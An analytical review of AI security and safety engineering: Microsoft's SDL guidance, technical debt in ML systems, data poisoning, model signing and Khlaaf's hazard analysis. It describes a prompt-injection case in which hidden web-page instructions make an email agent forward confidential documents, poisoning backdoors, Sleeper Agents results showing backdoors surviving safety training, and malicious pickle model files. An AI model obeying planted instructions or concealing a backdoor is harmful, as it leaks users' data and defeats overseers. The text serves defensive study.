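Progress on secure coding is harder to judge. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced guidance for AI in six areas of the SDL: threat modelling, observability (being able to see what a system is doing), protection of the system's memory, agent identity and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft wants training data and weights to have the same protection as source code. In its example, someone poisons a login system so that a picture of a raccoon with a monocle works as a skeleton key. Microsoft also promised engineers clear examples of good practice, much like those requested in the 2020 paper, but the announcement contains few.

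By 2020, researchers had toolkits for analyzing a model by running known evasion attacks against it. Tools that find a weakness without running the model were much rarer. Early in 2026, Microsoft published research on detecting backdoors in open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. The research includes a practical scanner, according to Microsoft's *AI and agents*. A reliable scanner would help buyers of ready-made models.

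Logging has become a larger task since 2020. In one example from Microsoft's guidance on observability, an email agent requests information from a research agent. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes them on, and the email agent then forwards confidential documents to an attacker. Nothing crashes or reports an error. To reconstruct the attack, investigators need to know what text each agent received, where the text came from and which tools the agent used. Microsoft suggests that a system may not be ready for release if its logs don't make this possible. Complete logs also contain users' private conversations, however, so a team has to decide before an incident how much to keep.

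Microsoft sells rules that work inside its monitoring products to detect attacks on its own AI services, but many don't give conclusive evidence of an attack. A playbook for investigators that Microsoft (2026) announced in June treats a jailbreak flag as only a possible attack. TechInformed reports that the playbook also treats more than 50 uses of the Copilot assistant by one person in an hour as worth checking, though a keen user could easily reach that number. Other companies can't adopt such rules as they are, so the wish for a common format remains largely unmet.

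#### Release checks and red teams

Practitioners now use the name MLSecOps for building security checks into the automated process that trains, tests and releases models. The SDL had to move in this direction anyway, because a single review months before release suits a boxed product but not a service that changes every week. Microsoft (2024) described a "continuous SDL" for this reason. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced tools to secure code, agents and models throughout development. An automated attack test can catch the return of a known weakness, but attackers who adapt can get past it, as they did with published defences.

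Red teams are meant to supply the attacks that nobody has automated. Siva Kumar and colleagues credited Facebook with the first AI red team in industry and considered the practice unexplored elsewhere, although Microsoft dates its own team to 2018. They proposed that developers estimate an attack's impact in a threat model and that the red team help estimate its likelihood, since risk depends on both.

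In its 2026 guidance on threat modelling, Microsoft warns against multiplying likelihood by impact. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions sounds negligible but may occur thousands of times a day in a service used worldwide. Microsoft therefore sets priorities by impact and uses likelihood only to choose the response. Multiplication would still give the right answer if an analyst counted failures per day, since two billion interactions a day would produce 2,000 failures. The better reason for caution is that an attacker can change the likelihood, as in the golf cart's case.

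Transparency centres seem to have made the least progress. Security companies have let visitors inspect source code, but a visitor who reads a model's weights learns almost nothing. Microsoft's six areas do not include outside inspection. Anthropic's prototype for checking that outputs come from approved weights would let visitors verify that one fact, but only if outsiders could run the check.

#### Vulnerability numbers and playbooks

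Chen and Babar date the first official vulnerability note for a commercial machine-learning product to 2020, so the CVE system can record such flaws. The CVE system works best for the code around a model. Foundjem and colleagues most often found familiar flaws in machine-learning software, such as buffer overflows and poor input checking. They also found groups of libraries and model-sharing sites without an effective way to track problems or pass on fixes.

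Severity is harder to score for a machine-learning model than for ordinary software, where the score can reflect how easily an attacker gets in and what access they gain. According to Microsoft's guidance on incident response, wrong medical information from a chatbot is far more serious than a wrong answer to a trivia question, even if the same weakness produced both. The score would therefore have to depend on the product that uses the model, and one model may be in hundreds of products.

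Incident-response playbooks now exist for at least some services. Investigators using Microsoft's June playbook establish who used the system and when, then list the files and emails that the assistant opened to estimate the extent of the damage. The ordinary audit logs don't contain the full text of prompts and answers, which investigators have to retrieve from another system. Some agents also work without identifying the user, so it may be impossible to tell who did what. The playbook covers much of the 2020 request for incident response and part of the request for forensics. But an investigator who suspects that someone poisoned a model before release needs the training data and its history, which conversation records don't contain.

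### Why a model is hard to patch

An engineer could fix the flaw that Code Red exploited by correcting the faulty line of code, then run the attack again to confirm that it failed. Microsoft has released most such fixes on a fixed day, Patch Tuesday, since 2003. A machine-learning model can't be fixed this way because it has no faulty line to correct. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked, but could not answer, how a company should patch a vulnerable model and how it could check that the new model works as well as the old one and lacks its vulnerabilities.

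Retraining a model may not remove the flaw. An input crafted to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task, even if their weights differ. Stickers that fool a stop-sign detector may therefore also fool its retrained version, which is trained on nearly the same images. Adding correctly labelled pictures of those stickers to the training data may defeat them, but the attacker can compute new ones against the new model.

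A backdoor is worse, because retraining on the same data may put it back. Engineers first have to find the poisoned examples, and as few as 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in the experiment described earlier. Further training on clean examples takes less work but is unreliable. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. Training the models against attacks sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

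Retraining can also change behaviour that had nothing to do with the flaw. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the old and new models on the same test set, f the share of inputs that the new model gets right and the old one got wrong, and b the share that it newly gets wrong. Then

e₂ = e₁ − f + b

Suppose the old detector makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images and the retrained one makes 190. The retrained detector may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 50 new ones. If most of the new errors are on stop signs at dusk, the car has become more dangerous at dusk, even though the detector makes fewer errors overall. Engineers therefore have to compare the two models image by image, and they can do so only for the conditions in the test set.

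The surrounding code may also depend on the old model. If the retrained network is just as accurate but gives lower confidence scores, the fixed threshold will discard signs that the car used to detect. Hidden dependencies like this are a form of technical debt, the extra work and risk that shortcuts in building a system create later.

Microsoft currently advises incident responders to block known harmful inputs or restrict access within the first hour. Over the next day, they should look for similar inputs and widen the blocks, mostly with automated tools. They should change the model or its safety filters last. Microsoft describes lists of blocked inputs as a losing strategy in the long run because attackers adapt, but the lists give responders time to make these changes.

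Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage, because a chatbot that passes a test once may answer the same question differently the next time. Engineers can roughly estimate the length of this period with the rule of three from aircraft testing. If a fault used to appear in one answer in 10,000, they need about 30,000 faultless answers to similar requests before they can claim with 95% confidence that it has become rarer. A busy service can collect that many quickly, but the estimate doesn't cover attackers, who will deliberately try different requests. If a detector has fixed weights, engineers can confirm at once that a particular picture no longer fools it, though any slightly different picture still might.

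The 2026 guidance on threat modelling overstates the difference between AI and ordinary software. It describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that engineers can remove every risk, and treats remaining risk as normal only for AI. Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that software would probably never be free of vulnerabilities, so designers should give programs few privileges and switch off features that most people don't need. That part of the SDL applies well to learned components because it doesn't depend on the program being correct. Microsoft now recommends giving an agent access only to the tools it needs and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions.

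Limits like these are harder to set for a component that has to act at once. When users corrupted Tay, Microsoft took it offline. A company can't easily do that with models that run on customers' devices. Chen and Babar cite a test in which attacks on such models succeeded against all ten Android apps selected. A car maker that learns of a working sticker attack can't switch off stop-sign detection in every car on the road. It has to leave the flaw in place for a while or send out a retrained network after whatever testing it has time for.

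## Technical debt in ML systems as a safety and security problem

The confidence threshold that no longer suits a retrained stop-sign detector is one example of technical debt, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. Like a loan, a shortcut can be sensible, but the extra work it causes grows the longer a team leaves it in place. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), argued from experience at Google that machine-learning systems are especially prone to technical debt because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus several of their own. These additional problems arise from how the parts of a system interact, so they are easy to miss when reading one file at a time. The paper is about maintenance, not attackers, but most of the shortcuts it describes also make tampering harder to notice and undo.

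### How the debt builds up

Entanglement means that changing one input to a model changes how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs. A golf cart that estimates distance from two sensors makes a simple example. If the sensors' errors are independent, average zero and have variances v₁ and v₂, the most accurate weighted average uses the weights

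w₁ = v₂/(v₁ + v₂) and w₂ = v₁/(v₁ + v₂)

With both variances at 1, each sensor gets a weight of one half. If engineers replace the first sensor with a better one, with a variance of 0.25, and retrain, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The second sensor now counts for much less, even though nobody changed it. The upgrade makes the cart more accurate in ordinary conditions, but an attacker who can add 5 metres to the first sensor's reading can now shift the estimate by 4 metres instead of 2.5.

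An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. Suppose a detector writes every stop sign it finds to a log, and another team builds a map of junctions from that log. Retraining the detector then changes the map. If someone poisons the detector, false signs end up in the map too, and nobody knows to warn the mapping team. Engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is available, so Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, a standard security measure that also solves this maintenance problem.

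Glue code moves data into and out of a general-purpose machine-learning package. Sculley and colleagues write that a mature system might end up with at least 95% glue code. Most of the code an attacker could exploit may therefore be ordinary code, for which Microsoft's older methods work well. But glue code ties a system to one package, which makes it hard to switch if the package turns out to be insecure. A common interface around the package makes switching easier.

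Models can also influence the data they later train on. Suppose a model predicts which roads will freeze, and a city sends salt trucks to those roads. The salt works, road crews report no ice, and the next version of the model learns that those roads don't freeze. To limit such feedback loops, Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomisation or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. Leaving icy roads unsalted at random would be unsafe, so this team would do better to record where the trucks went. Loops can also run between separate systems, such as the trading models of two investment firms that react to each other's bids. Neither firm is likely to find such a loop by testing its own model.

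### One unversioned data feed

An unstable data dependency is an input whose behaviour changes over time, often because another team or company controls it. Suppose a delivery company trains a model to predict ice on roads, using a data feed it buys from an outside supplier. The feed contains road temperatures from sensors and road crews' reports of whether they found ice. The company's software downloads the latest file and overwrites the previous one. The company's vans slow down wherever the model predicts ice.

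The sensors read 2 °C too low, so when the true temperature is t, the reading is r = t − 2. Ice forms when t ≤ 0 °C, and the model learns to predict ice when r ≤ −2. This works well until the supplier corrects the sensors without telling its customers, which makes r = t. The model now misses ice on roads between −2 and 0 °C. Sculley and colleagues warn that a silent correction like this can harm a model that has adapted to the error. According to the stopping-distance formula in the NIST study of stop-sign detectors, a van at 30 miles per hour needs more than 100 metres to stop on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, over twice as far as on a wet road.

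Retraining doesn't help at first. For readings between −2 and 0, the old records are labelled "no ice" and the new ones "ice", and the model predicts whichever label is more common. It keeps wrongly predicting "no ice" until more than half of the records in that range date from after the correction, which could take a whole winter.

An attacker who breaks into the supplier's account can use the same feed to add 250 false reports that a particular bridge was free of ice on frosty nights. These make up about 0.0125% of the two million training records, but the bridge has only 150 genuine reports from frosty nights, so the model learns that this bridge doesn't freeze. This is a backdoor triggered by a location. The company takes its test data from the same feed, so its tests count the model's wrong answers about the bridge as correct. In the poisoning experiment on language models, too, the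 number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data.

Five ordinary engineering practices help with both problems.

| Practice | The supplier's correction | The false reports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control: keep a dated copy of every download and note which copy trained each model | Separates readings from before and after the correction | Shows when the reports arrived | The copies preserve poisoned data too |
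| Provenance records: note the sensor, its software version and the account behind each record | Link the change to a sensor update | Link the reports to one account | An attacker inside the supplier can forge them |
| Automated data tests: check each download before using it | Reveal a jump in temperature readings | Reveal a bridge that suddenly stops freezing | They find only the patterns someone thought to test |
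| Release check: compare old and new models on inspections by the company's own staff | Stops a retrained model that still misses ice | Stops the poisoned model, if the inspections include the bridge | It doesn't run when only the live data change |
| Rollback: return to an earlier model and its data | Restores the scale the model expects | Removes the backdoor | Earlier versions may be poisoned as well |

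The two problems need different data tests. For the first, the company can compare 25 of the sensors with independent thermometers nearby. If the differences normally have a standard deviation of 1 °C, their average has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 °C, so a jump of 2 °C is ten standard errors. An average over the whole feed would not reveal the attack, because even if every false report gave a temperature 10 °C from the usual one, the overall mean would move by only about 0.001 °C. The effect is much larger in the reports for the bridge alone. If crews had found ice there on 90% of frosty nights, the false reports would lower that figure to 34%.

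Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring a model's predictions slice by slice, and the same idea works for data. But the number of slices grows quickly, and more slices produce more false alarms. If each of 5,000 stretches of road has its own test with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, someone has to investigate about five false alarms every time the tests run. An attacker who knows the slices can also choose a combination that no test covers, such as one road at one hour of the night.

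Rolling back to last month's model doesn't help after the supplier's correction, because that model was also trained on the old readings. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has checked the new version. This works for a table that changes slowly, but a van needs current temperatures. The team therefore has to subtract 2 °C from each new reading until it has trained a model on corrected data, and it can do this only if it knows about the correction. To roll back the poisoned model far enough, the team needs to know when the first false report arrived.

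### Bills of materials and signatures

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds models and data sets. One version is part of SPDX 3.0, an open format that the Linux Foundation community released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers wrote this version, which records each model's identifiers, versions, licences, type, training data and settings, evaluation measures and known limitations. For each data set, it records the source, supplier, intended use, known biases or sensitive contents, and how the data was collected and processed.

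The group considered 103 fields and kept far fewer because it valued adoption over completeness. Rajbahadur and colleagues give the total as 36, although their counts of 20 for models and 18 for data sets add up to 38. Only eleven fields are required. CycloneDX, a rival format, is more popular for managing vulnerabilities.

With such a list, the delivery company could find every model trained on the ice feed within minutes of learning about the false reports. The list would not have revealed that the reports were false, because it contains only what the people who compile it know and choose to declare.

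Model signing protects against changes made after training. A tool computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Changing even one weight changes the file's hash, so users can detect changes by checking the signature and recomputing the hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A valid signature shows only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, so the poisoned ice model would still have a valid signature if the company signed it.

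Model files can also contain malicious code. Many PyTorch models use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. In *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face Platform* (2025), the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whose files opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. The files were also broken, but the harmful instructions ran before loading failed with an error. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report.

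ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a trial of a new technique than a full attack, so the case shows that the technique works but doesn't show how often criminals use it. An accuracy test before release would have come too late, because the harm occurs when the files are loaded. Attackers can sign their own files, so a signature would have helped only if the user accepted files solely from known signers. A format such as safetensors is safer because it stores the weights without executable code.

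### Checklists and the evidence behind them

Two years after the original warning, Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), a Google group that included Sculley, turned much of it into a checklist in *The ML Test Score*. The checklist has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals:

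score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

A team with 6 points for data, 5 for its model, 5 for infrastructure and half a point for monitoring therefore scores 0.5. Taking the lowest score is sensible for safety, because excellent data tests don't help a team that never notices a failure in service. Several tests closely fit the ice model, including a notification when a data source changes and a quick way to roll back. The data section includes privacy controls, but no test checks whether someone has tampered with the data. Breck and colleagues also found that some teams at Google relied on whoever supplied their data to ensure its quality.

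*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies selected from 1,351 search results in four databases. It identifies 31 kinds of debt in seven classes: data and libraries, models and code, algorithms, design and architecture, operations, documentation and communication, and testing. Problems with data appeared in 27 studies, glue code in 18 and poor testing in 17. The review links the debts to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns, and collects 8 safety guidelines and 26 security guidelines for dealing with them.

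They link poor data management to unreliable behaviour. In their example, a bank renames fields in its transaction records without tracking the change, so its fraud detector misreads the input and raises many false alarms. They also link unused software to missed security updates. In that example, a team replaces a toolkit but leaves the old one installed, and months later a scanner finds a critical flaw in it. Both examples are plausible, though the second could happen in any software project, with or without machine learning.

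A review of this kind can't show how much harm any debt causes. The 45% for data problems is a share of studies, not of systems or accidents. The studies aren't independent, since the 2015 paper is one of the 60 and later researchers adopted its vocabulary. Entanglement appears in only four studies, including the 2015 paper. The 18 concerns also overlap, because interpretability, bias and attacks with crafted inputs appear under both safety and security. Some links look provisional, and the preprint still has the note "not sure double check" beside the debts linked to one guideline. Tukur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the guidelines in industry.

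Most of the support for the wider claim that engineering discipline makes learned systems safer is expert opinion. Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience. Rajbahadur and colleagues tested their format by comparing it with regulations and industry uses, interviewing ten practitioners and running one industrial case study. These tests show that the format is usable, but not that its users have fewer accidents.

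*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined ten years of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had causes unrelated to machine learning. Ordinary engineering should prevent many such failures, although an outage is not necessarily dangerous, and the study covers one pipeline at one company. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 313 practitioners about 29 practices. Adoption of the practices predicted how respondents rated outcomes such as traceability and software quality. But the respondents were judging their own teams, and well-funded teams may both follow more practices and build better software.

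The case for particular checks is stronger than the case for discipline in general. A team without old copies of its data can't restore them, so the value of keeping copies doesn't need a trial. A team could measure the benefit of the data tests with little effort by planting faults in a copy of the feed. If the tests catch 17 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 62% to 97%, provided that the planted faults resemble real ones. That assumption is reasonable for accidents the team has seen before but much weaker for attacks, because an attacker will look for faults that nobody planted.

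### Why teams leave the debt in place

Most machine-learning experiments fail, so writing careful code for each one would waste time. This becomes a problem when the code from a successful experiment goes straight into a product. Tukur and colleagues found this problem in 11 of their 60 studies. Teams also tend to leave old experiments in the code as branches that a setting can switch on. Ten such branches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and few teams will test them all. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

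Data scientists and software engineers often work in separate teams with different priorities. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* and found that friction centred on requirements, data and the integration of models into products. With the ice feed, data scientists might assume that engineers check the downloads, while the engineers consider the contents of the data the data scientists' responsibility. A security team may know about neither the feed nor the model. Sculley and colleagues recommend putting researchers and engineers on the same team, and note that the same person often does both jobs. This addresses the source of the friction, but the organisation needs enough people with both skills, and few of them will also have security skills.

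Retraining takes a lot of time, even when everyone agrees on what to do. Sculley and colleagues advise teams to look regularly for inputs that contribute little, by leaving out each input in turn and evaluating the result. Removing these inputs would also close off sources that an attacker could use. But a model with 200 inputs that takes six hours to train needs 1,200 hours for one round of this, or 50 days on a single machine. The method can also mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because leaving out either one makes no difference, but leaving out both might ruin the model. Teams also have to retest every cleaned-up version, as they do after patching a flaw in a model.

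Documentation is often too sparse to support any of these practices. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, a short standard description of a model and its uses. Fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks, limitations and biases. Writing documentation takes time, and the people who do it are often not machine-learning specialists.

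Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards and their equivalents for data sets, since the existing standards leave security out. The proposal is reasonable, but people who skip the section on risks may well skip this one too, and some would not know what to write. In a survey by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two thirds of practitioners called security important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks on models that the researchers listed. Fields that software can fill in automatically, such as the version of the training data and the hashes of the model's files, are more likely to be complete. A person still has to work out and describe who might want to corrupt the ice feed, and how.

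## A proposal to borrow from system safety engineering, and its warning about security methods

Before anyone can fill in the security section of a model card, someone has to work out what could go wrong and who would be harmed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes a procedure for this, largely borrowed from the engineers who assess military equipment and other dangerous systems. Khlaaf wrote the paper for Trail of Bits, a security company, and a preprint followed in June 2026. She also warns that AI developers had taken methods from hardware safety and computer security without noticing what those methods were for.

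### Doing the job and doing no harm

Khlaaf illustrates her main distinction with two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement describes what people want the car to do, which is to get into the lane it needs for a turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that reaches its lane by cutting in front of a van would meet the system requirement but break the safety requirement if the van had to brake harder than that limit.

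The number makes the safety requirement easy to test. Suppose the van is approaching Δv metres per second faster than the car, and its driver takes r seconds to react and then brakes at a. If the car holds its speed, the gap between them has to be at least

g = Δv·r + Δv²/(2a)

The gap has to be 35 metres if the van is travelling at 30 metres per second and the car at 20, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 2 metres per second squared. A tester can give the car a 30-metre gap and see whether it waits. The requirement doesn't cover a speeding van, so engineers need a separate rule for one.

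Khlaaf uses the distinction to criticise the way AI researchers equate safety with alignment. System requirements record what people intend and value, so in her view alignment is one kind of system requirement. Developers who show that a model does what they intended have not shown that it is safe, because what they intended may itself cause harm. Khlaaf argues that even when developers intend a model not to hurt anyone, someone has to look for harm separately, because a complicated system can meet well-meant specifications and still do damage nobody foresaw. This seems right, and it makes the dispute partly about procedure, since developers need a check that doesn't take their goals as the standard, whatever those goals are.

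### Why a parts list is not enough

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and what would follow. The method suits relays and pumps, because engineers know what each part should do and have records of how often it breaks. Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that a design fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Khlaaf adds that the designers of a learned component decide how the model learns but not what it learns. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so it can miss accidents in which every part works as specified.

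She also describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic, which isn't true of every network, but her argument needs only systematic failure. Let P(c) be the share of trips that take place in condition c, and let f(c) be 1 if the detector fails in that condition and 0 if it works. The failure rate is

R = Σ P(c)·f(c)

If a detector fails whenever there is thick fog, and only then, its failure rate R is 1% in a region where 1% of trips are foggy and 20% in a valley where 20% are. Khlaaf goes slightly too far when she calls it infeasible to measure software safety through failure rates, since engineers could measure R in either place. But they can't list a single failure rate for the detector, as they can for a pump, because R depends on the surroundings as much as on the detector. An attacker who can choose the conditions c can raise R to 100% by always choosing fog.

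In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe reaches a similar conclusion from the work of Nancy Leveson, who argued that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He discusses software that predicts where crime will occur, an example he had examined with Deborah Raji in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. Even if researchers adjust such a model to pass a statistical test of fairness, officers who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may be used to train the next model. The hazard lies in this feedback loop between the model and the police, so Dobbe wants analysts to include both. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he welcomes the attention to system safety in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks, but criticises the narrowly technical discussion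 around it.

Khlaaf doesn't want to abandon FMEA. Engineers can still use it on individual hardware parts, within an assessment that covers the whole system.

### Protecting the system or protecting the world

Like Qi and colleagues, Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by what needs protection. She concludes that a threat model can't replace a hazard analysis, because the first is meant to protect the system and the second its surroundings. For a coding assistant, a threat model would cover theft of the weights and poisoning of the training data. It could easily leave out the case where a programmer accepts a dangerously flawed suggestion, because that involves no attacker.

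She also objects to the scores that often accompany threat models. Some researchers had proposed bounties for people who find harmful behaviour in AI, with rankings based on schemes like DREAD, which scores a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Khlaaf considers these scores subjective and points out that they rate particular vulnerabilities, not the design of the whole system. The criticism is fair, but the likelihood ratings in her own method also rely on judgement.

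Khlaaf thinks AI developers also misuse the borrowed term "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers often use the word for a search for prompts that produce harmful answers, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing. A customer who hears that a model has passed red-teaming may wrongly conclude that its operators can cope with an attack. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) appears to misuse the term too, since it lists red-teaming among the ways to check that hazard controls work.

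Khlaaf still includes threat modelling in the larger assessment because she counts a threat as a possible type of hazard, as in security-informed safety. The golf cart example supports this, since someone who falsified the planner's data could make the cart hit a person. Khlaaf's severity scale also includes the loss of assets, so it can cover thefts that injure nobody.

### From operating conditions to a safety requirement

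The first step in Khlaaf's procedure is to define the operational design domain (ODD). Makers of self-driving cars use an ODD to state, for example, that a car can drive itself on motorways in clear weather. She extends the idea to other AI systems with five categories:

- the application, such as health or finance;
- the people involved, from users to those who label the training data;
- the "vector", meaning the route by which a hazard enters or spreads, such as a sensor or the training data;
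- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- the assets at stake.

Only the first of these looks much like a car's ODD. The others work more like HAZOP guidewords, prompting assessors to think of hazards. The assessors still have to add limits equivalent to "clear weather". Next, they go through the combinations and record each hazard with its trigger and possible effects. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images include too few people with darker skin, so it is more likely to miss their cancers.

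Assessors then rate each hazard for severity and likelihood. The scale comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard *System Safety*, which converts the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
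| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Khlaaf rates the skin-cancer hazard 2B, critical and probable, but leaves the columns for mitigations and the final rating empty. In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues took the analysis of a hazard further for OpenAI's original Codex, a language model trained on public code and available to programmers through GitHub's Copilot assistant. Codex tended to continue flawed code with more flaws, even when the programmer had made the first mistake by accident. The first two rows of the table below are an illustration that places Codex at an invented web shop. The other rows come from the 2022 analysis.

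| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application and users | A shop's website; professional programmers who review each suggestion |
| Vector and assets | The code already in the file; customers' personal data |
| Trigger | A programmer asks Copilot to improve code that contains a bug |
| Effect | The finished program is insecure and exposes its users |
| First rating | 2B |
| Controls | Tools that scan the code for flaws; training against malicious suggestions; documentation of the model's limits |
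| Rating with controls | 2C |
| Checks on the controls | Red-teaming and human evaluation |

Under the 2022 analysis's decision rules, a rating of 2B means operations must stop until someone fixes the problem. A rating of 2C is "undesirable", and senior managers have to accept or reject the risk. The published example is simplified and ends at 2C. Under Khlaaf's 2023 procedure, engineers repeat the cycle until no undesirable risk remains, so this hazard would need another round.

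The last step is to turn the controls into safety requirements. The shop's system requirement might be that the assistant completes code as the programmer intends. A matching safety requirement could be that the assistant shall not insert code that puts a visitor's unchecked text into a database command, even if the surrounding code already does so. That flaw can let a visitor read other customers' records by typing commands into a form. Both requirements are illustrations, since Khlaaf and colleagues stopped at the controls. To test the safety requirement, engineers could request completions for 3,000 files that contain the flaw and apply the rule of three, as in aircraft testing. Other kinds of flaw would need their own requirements and tests.

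The Department of Defense also ranks the ways to control a hazard. Removing the hazard by design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, then protective devices, then warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and the department advises against relying on them alone for critical hazards. Documentation of Codex's limits belongs in this last group. A scanner that blocks flawed code is a protective device, and it still works when a tired programmer has stopped reading the suggestions carefully.

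### A model without a fixed use

The web shop can define how it will use Codex, but a company that offers a general-purpose model to everyone can't define in advance how it will be used. Khlaaf thinks the lack of an ODD has made the risks of such models intractable to assess. She proposes assessing each intended application separately, just as aviation regulators certify a particular design rather than vehicles in general.

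Even one application is a lot of work. Khlaaf's lists contain 16 roles for people, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. Counting "none" as a twentieth characteristic, there are

16 × 17 × 20 × 7 = 38,080

combinations, which would take about 635 hours at one minute each. Assessors would in practice skip most of them, so the result would depend on how well they chose the rest. Khlaaf presents a position paper, not a trial, and doesn't show that teams using her lists find more hazards than other teams.

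Other frameworks deal with the same difficulty in different ways. *AI Hazard Management* (2023), which presents a general method for tracing the causes of AI risks, lists an inadequately specified ODD first among its hazards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) accepts that nobody can list every harm. It offers structured, broad categories, lets them overlap so that assessors notice interactions, and leaves the list of individual hazards open. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) limits its central claim to a system operating "within its defined scope". That claim also combines achieving the intended outcomes with avoiding unacceptable risks, which Khlaaf wants engineers to examine separately.

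Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, largely share Khlaaf's view. Robin Bloomfield helped develop security-informed safety, and John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International. They argue that engineers should pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", and that regulators should focus on the deployed system. When a system has a specific purpose, such as logistics, engineers can identify its hazards, quantify them and work out how dependable it has to be. This is much harder for a general language model that can also operate a computer, because often nobody can specify a correct result. The model may also do harm by working well, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

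That last hazard is a problem for any method that begins with an application. The person who wants the weapon won't assess the risk, so the developer has to consider the danger before releasing the model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge such hazards and want research on protections inside and outside the system, along with new methods of hazard analysis. Their earlier paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), compared developers' safety frameworks with the engineering of critical systems. Assessing each application is a good way for the web shop to manage its risks, but the model's developer also needs to test for dangerous abilities that no customer has asked for.

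### Likelihoods that nobody can look up

Half of each rating is a likelihood, but Khlaaf treats estimating likelihoods as outside the scope of her paper. The Department of Defense's verbal definitions are ambiguous when thousands of programmers share one model on a server. The department defines a "probable" event as one that will occur several times in the life of an item, and "item" could mean the model, one programmer's use of it or one finished program.

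Khlaaf and colleagues based their estimates for Codex partly on tests of its abilities. Codex handled two or three related variables but did poorly with four or more, and it could not design a program that spanned several modules. They therefore assigned a rating of 1E, catastrophic but improbable, to the hazard of a malicious group using it to build a weapon. They warned that the risk could grow as the model improved, so a rating like this needs to be revised with every new version.

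With controls in place, such as a limit on the number of requests, the rating changed from 1E to 3E. This is odd, because such limits might make a weapon harder to build but would not make it less deadly. The change also had no practical effect, because the 2022 decision rules treat both ratings as acceptable after a review by management.

In the standard that Khlaaf borrows from, the Department of Defense warns that engineers can't assess software risk from severity and probability alone, because past data can't show how often a new software function will fail. They should also consider how much control the software has, which ranges from having no effect on safety to acting autonomously when nobody can intervene in time. The more control it has and the worse the possible harm, the more analysis it needs. If autonomous software could cause a catastrophe, engineers must analyse its requirements,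 architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they don't complete this work, they have to record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

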